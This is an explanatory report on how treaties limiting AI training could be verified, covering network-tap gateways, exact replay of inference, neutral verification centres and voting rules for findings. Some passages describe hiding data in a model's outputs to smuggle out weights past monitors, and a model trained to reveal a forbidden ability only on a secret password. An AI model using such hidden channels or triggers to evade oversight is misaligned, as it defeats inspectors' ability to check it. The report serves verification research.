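The design is for two sides. Five states could each add a hash processor, and one honest processor would be enough to expose a false hash. But all five processors would read E's traffic, so E would have to guard five outgoing lines. Any state could also falsely report a mismatch. Cankaya's draft lists as an open question how to raise an alarm securely when processors disagree.

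A could still try to learn E's secrets by guessing. If each hash covered a single word, A could hash every word in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip running for a month could recover any meaningful passage shorter than about seven words or word pieces. Hashing 100 packets together makes guessing infeasible.

### How much it would catch, and how much could leak

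If 0.1% of E's records are false, the sampling formula puts A's chance of finding at least one with 3,200 random challenges at

1 − 0.999^3,200 = 96%

Suppose E trains a forbidden model on 200 of its 200,000 chips and submits false records of the work those chips should have done. The 200 chips would need about 58 days to reach the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty. If A made a single round of 3,200 challenges in that time, E would have a 4% chance of going undetected. If A made 3,200 new challenges every day, E's chance of going undetected for three days would be below 0.01%.

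E would have to keep all the content that A might ask for. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would be up to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year for 100,000 chips that answer users around the clock. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce this.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it usually picks each one partly at random. The secure facility can repeat the random choices if E records how it made them. Tiny rounding differences remain, however, so the facility has to accept answers that almost match, and E could hide a message in that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the room for it at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a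 second, the worst case is

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits a second

At that speed, E could smuggle out a forbidden 1-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes every chip is fully busy and E can manipulate all the answers. The table shows how much longer other leaks would take for the same model.

| Hidden route out of the data centre | Speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
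| Model outputs, worst case | 40 million bits a second | 2.3 days |
| Model outputs, if better checks cut the leak a hundredfold (invented figure) | 400,000 bits a second | 8 months |
| Physical signals such as radio, if limited to 1,000 bits a second | 1,000 bits a second | 250 years |
| Faked equipment failures | About 1,000 bits a day | 22 million years |

Slow leaks are harmless if the secret is a whole model, but more serious if E wants only a short answer, such as the result of a military calculation. Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to try to stop every bit from leaking.

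### Repeating a computation exactly

The leak through model outputs would shrink towards zero if the facility could reproduce E's computation to the last bit. This is difficult because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together.

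Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are mostly not random. Under the same conditions, different chips of the same type gave identical results. He found true randomness only in certain routines, used for compressed models, that add numbers in the order they arrive. Most of the conditions stay fixed while a model runs, so E would need to log little more than the number of requests in each batch.

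Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. He tested it on a complete pass through a language model with 4 billion parameters. Inspectors could therefore check E's work without owning or trusting the same chips. A mismatch in the rounding could also show that E misreported its hardware or software.

The program is a proof of concept that Cankaya did not design for speed. A bigger problem is that it covers inference, while the five states' rule limits training. In the comments on Cankaya's system overview, one reader objected that exact replay would require freezing the whole software system or rechecking it after every update. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on those before it. Cankaya suggests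 starting with inference and examining finished models until methods for training are ready.

Zero-knowledge proofs, like those in Perry's system for warhead records, might one day replace the secure facility. Cankaya's draft cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work was false. But these proofs use whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding within a proof is an unsolved problem.

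### What the gateway does not cover

The gateway's designers assume that it controls the only exit, but E owns the building and could try to send signals by radio, through the power lines or by heat. Someone would have to guard the site, check who goes in and out, and monitor it for such signals. In his draft, Cankaya proposes shielding, filters on power lines and deliberate radio noise. He notes that existing shielded rooms aim for almost no leakage and that their power filters are made in small batches, mostly by hand. A treaty would need cheaper protection for many buildings.

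The gateway also does not stop undeclared computation inside the building. E could train a forbidden model on chips that it reports as idle and keep the result inside. If legitimate work kept nearly all the chips busy, little capacity was left for this, but to show that, A needs to know how busy the chips were. Power meters could help, since a chip draws far more power when training than when idle. Taps between the chips would add another check.

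Training across several sites is harder to monitor because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data over long distances. Cankaya suggests sampling these links at random. He acknowledges that the scheme does not cover undeclared data centres.

### The quickest route, or not ready

The main argument for off-chip monitoring is that it could be deployed sooner. Chips with secure monitoring features may not be widespread until the 2030s, but Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Many of the parts are already on sale. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 billion bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months,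 and even a test with a single AI server would be fairly realistic.

Other researchers have reached a similar view. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on what to build first: off-chip devices that operators can add to existing data centres, along with a secure facility for checking the data. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed related methods, including analogue sensors and repeated computation, at another workshop in May 2026. The participants already worked on verification or were interested in it, so their agreement is weak evidence that rival governments would accept such a system.

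The argument against monitoring from outside the chip is that nobody has shown it working. Cankaya and colleagues had not validated the gateway design in hardware when they published it in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. According to Cankaya's later draft, nobody has yet built a traffic cleaner directly into a programmable chip's circuits, which a treaty would probably require. Engineers at the company Amodo Design are still studying whether the fastest fibre links will work with splitters, which take some of the light. The power-probe experiments of September and November 2026 each used a single chip.

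False alarms may be harder to solve than the problems above. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The reader who criticised exact replay also pointed out that a cheat could hide among the false alarms and wait for inspectors to get used to ignoring them. Cankaya agrees that the parties need a procedure for telling faults from violations, but has not designed one.

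Off-chip monitoring still looks like the faster of the two approaches, because engineers can already test taps and meters with equipment they can buy. A first version could probably make large violations at declared sites much riskier, for example by detecting a training run that uses most of a data centre supposedly devoted to inference. Detecting a small training run is much further off, because it requires good isolation of the building and reliable replay of training, which are both at an early stage.

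## Third-party monitors and who decides that a rule was broken

Suppose a network tap at E's data centre records a fingerprint that does not match the data E later hands over. State A suspects a forbidden training run, and E blames a faulty storage drive. E refuses to show the data to A, so somebody else has to examine it, and somebody then has to decide whether E broke the rule.

A third-party monitor could do both jobs, but whether it strengthens the regime depends on what it replaces. In the five-state example, the members had an 83% chance of detecting a violation by looking separately. If an international inspectorate had a 60% chance by itself, the combined chance of detection would be 93%, provided the members kept looking too and the chances were independent. If the members relied on the inspectorate instead, the chance would fall to 60%, and E would have only one organisation to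 corrupt.

Secrets are safer if only the inspectorate holds them. A file that all five states held had a 27% chance of leaking in a year, compared with an assumed 5% if only the inspectorate holds it. The members would therefore be better off letting a neutral body hold their secrets, but not making it their only observer.

### Rivals, inspectorates and neutral hosts

| | Rivals check each other | International inspectorate | Neutral host state |
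|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the staff? | Each government | The agency, mostly from member states | The host, or an agency based there |
| Who supplies the equipment? | The inspecting state | The agency, often with help from rich members | Both rivals, under joint inspection |
| Who pays? | Each government | All members, but some pay far more | Whoever the agreement names |
| Who holds the data? | Each inspecting state | The agency | A facility on the host's territory |
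| Who can apply pressure? | The inspectors' own government | Large funders, and states that control access | Powerful neighbours and trading partners |

Rivals have the strongest motive to find a violation, but also to spy or exaggerate. An inspectorate weakens both motives by employing its own staff, but it still depends on its members for equipment and money. UNSCOM used American equipment in Iraq, and the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which gives it influence even if it never orders inspectors to do anything. A neutral host country avoids some of this dependence, but a small one may find it hard to resist pressure from a large country.

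An international body could also check national regulators instead of data centres. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification and compare it to the oversight of civil aviation, where international officials assess whether each country enforces common standards. In another version, experts from other member states evaluate a country, as governments already do for rules against money laundering. Inspected parties tend to prefer indirect verification because fewer outsiders see their secrets. But if only a country's own regulator sees its data centres, that regulator can hide a violation if it is dishonest.

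Cloud companies could act as intermediaries too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. This check might catch a foreign customer using chips in D. It would do little about a developer that owns its chips, or a cloud company that takes orders from E's government.

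### A data centre that both sides have checked

A mutually verified data centre would let a computer, rather than a foreign inspector, examine E's secrets. In the version Harack and colleagues propose, A and E build, maintain and secure the facility together, and a neutral state or international institution runs it. Both sides inspect the hardware and monitor it afterwards. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.

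A test of a secret model could work like this:

1. While E trains the model, hardware in its own data centre sends A cryptographic commitments to the code, data and results.
2. E sends the model and the training records to the neutral centre. Two layers of encryption, one with a key from each side, prevent either side from reading them alone.
3. Both sides inspect the program that will examine the files. A can keep its test questions secret, and E can keep its model secret.
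4. The centre checks the files against the commitments and runs the program.
5. Both sides receive the agreed result, such as "below the limit", and the centre erases the files.

To check the five states' limit, the centre would need to repeat samples of the training run and count the operations. A rule on what models can do, such as a ban on models that can design biological weapons, would require testing the finished model.

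In a stricter version, E can't use the finished model until A releases its key. Harack and colleagues see this as a way to make E resolve doubts quickly, since an idle model is expensive. But A could abuse the arrangement to delay a competitor's product, so the agreement would need a deadline or a neutral holder for A's key.

Each side still has to trust several things:

| | What E must believe | What A must believe |
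|---|---|---|
| Hardware | It has no hidden way to send E's secrets out | It does not falsify results |
| Program | It reveals only the agreed result | It can recognise a violation |
| Files | The centre really erases them | They include all the work that E should have submitted |
| Host state | It will not seize the files or let A copy them | It will not let E tamper with the test |

The centre's computers are probably the hardest part to trust, because both sides may suspect whoever made them. Running each test on machines from two rival suppliers would guard against false results, but either machine could leak the model.

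Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. They add that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities. Cutting the facility off from outside networks would help, but it would also make remote monitoring difficult. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing hardware-based checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

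### What the OpenMined demonstration tested

The closest practical test so far is the pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the participants showed how several organisations can jointly inspect a program and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Each organisation learned the result without seeing the others' data.

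Harack considers the method ready for wide use on work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He does not think it is safe to assume that confidential computing, the technology behind it, can protect state secrets from a great power.

The participants in the demonstration also cooperated, so it did not test what happens when one tries to break into the machine or submits a false model. Even a perfect version would examine only what the developer submits, so it could not show that E had no other model on undeclared chips.

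### Where to put it

Wherever A and E put the centre, the host government can surround it, cut its power or seize it. Harack and colleagues compare it to an embassy, which a foreign government can guard but cannot defend against the host's army. E would fear theft of its models if the centre were in A, and A would fear theft of its secret tests if the centre were in E. They therefore suggest putting it in a neutral country.

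To guard against seizure, each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data. This helps keep the data confidential, but it also means either side could stop verification at any time. E might even wipe the devices just before a test it expected to fail. The agreement would have to treat an unexplained wipe as grounds for further inspection, and E would need to keep the original files so that a second centre could repeat the test.

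Having several centres in different countries would also prevent any one host from threatening to close the only centre. If each of three centres had a 10% chance of closing in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of all three closing that year would be 0.1%. But sending a model to all three would increase the risk of a leak, from 2% to about 6% if each centre had a 2% chance of leaking it. Sending each model to one centre and keeping the others as backups would be safer.

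Harack and colleagues also consider placing much larger amounts of computing power in neutral countries, for ordinary AI development as well as verification. If E kept 40% of its chips there, it would risk losing them by leaving the agreement. States could move their chips in small, equal steps, so that none had much more at risk than the others. The risk of losing chips would make a state's promise to stay more credible, but governments that want to be able to leave may refuse because of it.

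### Who checks the tests

A's tests could be a form of espionage. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether E's military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result might reveal a weakness in E's weapons without showing whether E kept the agreement.

Even yes-or-no answers can together reveal a design. If each answer halves the number of possible designs, 20 answers can identify one design out of about a million. E therefore needs a limit on the number of questions and a right to refuse some of them.

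E could protect itself by reading all the tests in advance, but it could then train its model to pass those particular tests. Some tests may also contain dangerous knowledge. Harack notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to include such knowledge.

Someone therefore has to test the secret tests, and someone may then want to check that person's work. Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies, though they do not claim to have solved this problem. Experts from neutral states could see more of the material than either rival. Several states could write their own checking programs and compare the results. A could also commit to its test before learning how the others will check it, so that it could not adapt a spying test to pass their checks.

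E can also cheat by hiding what its model can do. It might, for example, train the model to show a forbidden ability only after receiving a secret password. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether even skilled people with full access would always notice. One possible check is to train small models with E's method on known data and see whether E's large model performs worse than their results would suggest. A limit on computation avoids much of this difficulty, because inspectors can measure the training run without discovering everything the model can do.

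When automated tests give an unclear answer, human assessors could examine selected files inside the centre and report one yes or no for each question. Because the assessors' memories can't be erased afterwards, Harack and colleagues mention a temporary ban on working for governments or major AI companies and, in extreme cases, years of living in an isolated facility. They consider the extreme version unworkable in most situations. They also suggest a low-tech way for assessors to report their answers, using flags visible from outside the building.

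### How many votes make a violation

Members have to agree on what the evidence means, however good it is. If a finding needs q votes from n members, q dishonest members can convict an innocent state, and n − q + 1 can block a true finding. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes false convictions harder also makes obstruction easier. The table applies this to the five states, counting a guilty state among those blocking the finding.

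| Votes needed for a finding | Dishonest states needed to convict an innocent member | Allies a guilty member needs to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Impossible, because the accused has a vote | 0 |

Banning E from voting on its own case would make little difference if a finding still needs three votes. A guilty E would never vote against itself, so it needs two allies to block the finding whether or not it can vote. The ban would matter more under a unanimity rule, because E could otherwise block the finding alone.

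Honest states may also abstain because they are unsure or want to avoid a quarrel. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The board has 35 members but counts only votes for and against. If it had required two-thirds of all members, the finding would have needed 24 votes and would have failed.

An inspection does less harm than a false finding, so it makes sense to require fewer votes for an inspection than for a finding. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 states) vote to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 states could block it by withholding their votes. Challenge inspections are much harder to block, yet no state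 requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easy legal route does not guarantee that governments will use it.

If two states in a dispute always vote for themselves, a single neutral judge added to break ties decides every case alone and becomes the only person worth bribing. If each judge has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a panel of three neutral judges would have a corrupt majority only 2.8% of the time, assuming the judges are independent. If all three live in the same host country, its government might be able to pressure them together.

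### Syria: from one veto to 42 votes

The UN Security Council has 15 members and needs nine votes for a decision. Any one of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block a decision alone by vetoing it.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. An existing OPCW mission established whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, and the joint investigation was created to identify who had used them. It found the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and the Islamic State group responsible for two.

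The investigation into chemical attacks in Syria had a fixed term, and Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed three proposals to extend it in October and November 2017. The first veto came two days before the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia argued that their methods were poor, partly because they had not visited the town, which they had judged too dangerous. Even if the complaint was valid, ending the investigation did not produce better evidence.

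Other governments then took the question to the full membership of the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so opponents would have needed 42 votes to defeat it against 82 in favour, whereas one veto was enough to block a decision in the UN Security Council.

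By early 2024 the OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team had attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State. The team retained the OPCW's technical skills and could use its earlier evidence. The Syrian government refused to let the team into the country, so it had to rely on interviews, samples, satellite images and other evidence available from outside. Russia rejected the team's authority, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame. OPCW staff gained much better access to Syria in 2025, after rebels had overthrown the government, but a verification regime cannot count on a change of government to gain access.

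### North Korea: watching without the United Nations

A similar veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council created the eight-member panel in 2009 and had to renew it every year. In March 2024, 13 members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said it wanted a time limit on the sanctions themselves. It also had a more direct interest, since the panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons in violation of those sanctions.

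In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a replacement for the panel, called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, came out in May 2025, 13 months after the panel's mandate ended.

| | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW team for Syria | Expert staff, earlier evidence and the backing of an international treaty body | Access to Syria until the change of government, and a mandate from the Security Council |
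| Monitoring team for North Korea | Intelligence from member states and regular publication | A UN mandate, and the participation of China and Russia |

When a new team replaced the UN panel on North Korea, monitoring lost more legitimacy than access, since the panel had never been able to inspect the country freely. Chinese and Russian experts had served on the panel, so its reports carried some weight even with governments that distrusted Washington. The new team's members are all allies or close partners of the United States, but Russia can no longer delay or weaken the reports from the inside.

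Both bodies were vulnerable because they had expiry dates. The sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, and any permanent member that wanted to keep them could veto their removal, so Russia could end the monitoring but not the sanctions. An AI inspectorate would be much harder to shut down if it continued until the members voted to close it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea for punishment. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure prevented obstruction by letting one accuser bring back the sanctions, but this leaves an innocent state with little protection against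 a false accusation.

### Giving every member the evidence

Even if a veto blocks a formal finding, governments can still draw conclusions from evidence they already have. This is the best argument for sending raw evidence to every member, as the test-ban network does. A corrupt secretariat could not then hide a violation, and one honest government with good analysts could point out what the others had missed.

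Sharing raw evidence can also protect an honest secretariat. The OPCW concluded in 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma the previous year. Leaked documents then showed that some inspectors disputed parts of the analysis. An internal inquiry found that two of them had broken confidentiality rules and lacked the full evidence, but Russia and other critics used the leaks to attack the chlorine finding. Much of the evidence was confidential, so outsiders could not settle the argument by examining it.

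However, ground tremors reveal few commercial secrets, while detailed records from an AI data centre might reveal a model's design. If each of the five states received those records, E would again face the 27% yearly risk of a leak. Small states without analysts might gain little from the raw data. A hostile government could also publish a misleading selection of it.

One compromise would be to sort the evidence by how much it reveals. Every member could receive the commitments, the alarms and slow power readings for whole buildings. E would keep the underlying records until someone challenged them. The records would then go to the mutually verified data centre, where any member could propose a program to run on them, within the limit on questions. The members would still judge the case separately, but none of them would need a copy of E's secrets.

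A state could also delay disclosure. Harack and colleagues describe an escrow in which a state seals information cryptographically and reveals it later, once it is less sensitive. They warn that the sealed information could be false, so the other side should be able to open some of it early, preferably chosen at random. Escrow would suit information about old training methods better than evidence of a violation in progress, which the other participants need at once.

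### Where AI diplomacy stands

Governments have started to call for independent oversight of AI, but they have not given any international body the power to inspect a data centre or make a binding finding. In February 2026, 86 countries signed a statement at a summit in Delhi that contained only voluntary initiatives. The United States signed it, although the head of its delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

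The US government has preferred arrangements with companies. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary deal that includes an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Elon Musk of xAI said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* reports that the deal has no stated way to hold companies liable for breaches.

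The Paris Call for AI security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, goes somewhat further. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a common format and improve warnings about serious incidents. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

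The dpa-AFX report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists six governments among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and the United States (represented by its Treasury Secretary) took part in the meeting but are not on the list, and neither is China. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, however, counts Japan as an early supporter. Support had grown to 17 states and 10 AI developers by a UN summit in Barbados two weeks later, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

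At that summit, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as wanting it "backed by independent and credible oversight". Head Topics reports that his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The summit did not discuss military AI.

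In February, Guterres announced the appointment of a new UN scientific panel of 40 experts (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). In June the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Such a panel can help governments agree on the science, but investigating whether a particular state has broken a rule is a different job.

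Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's proposal, which calls for independent tests of advanced models and for countries to report serious incidents across borders. Reporting duties are easy to neglect, and Harack and colleagues note that governments have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies, despite international rules that require it. Independent tests would produce better evidence about the models that companies submit, but would not reveal a secret training run in a state that never agreed to inspections.
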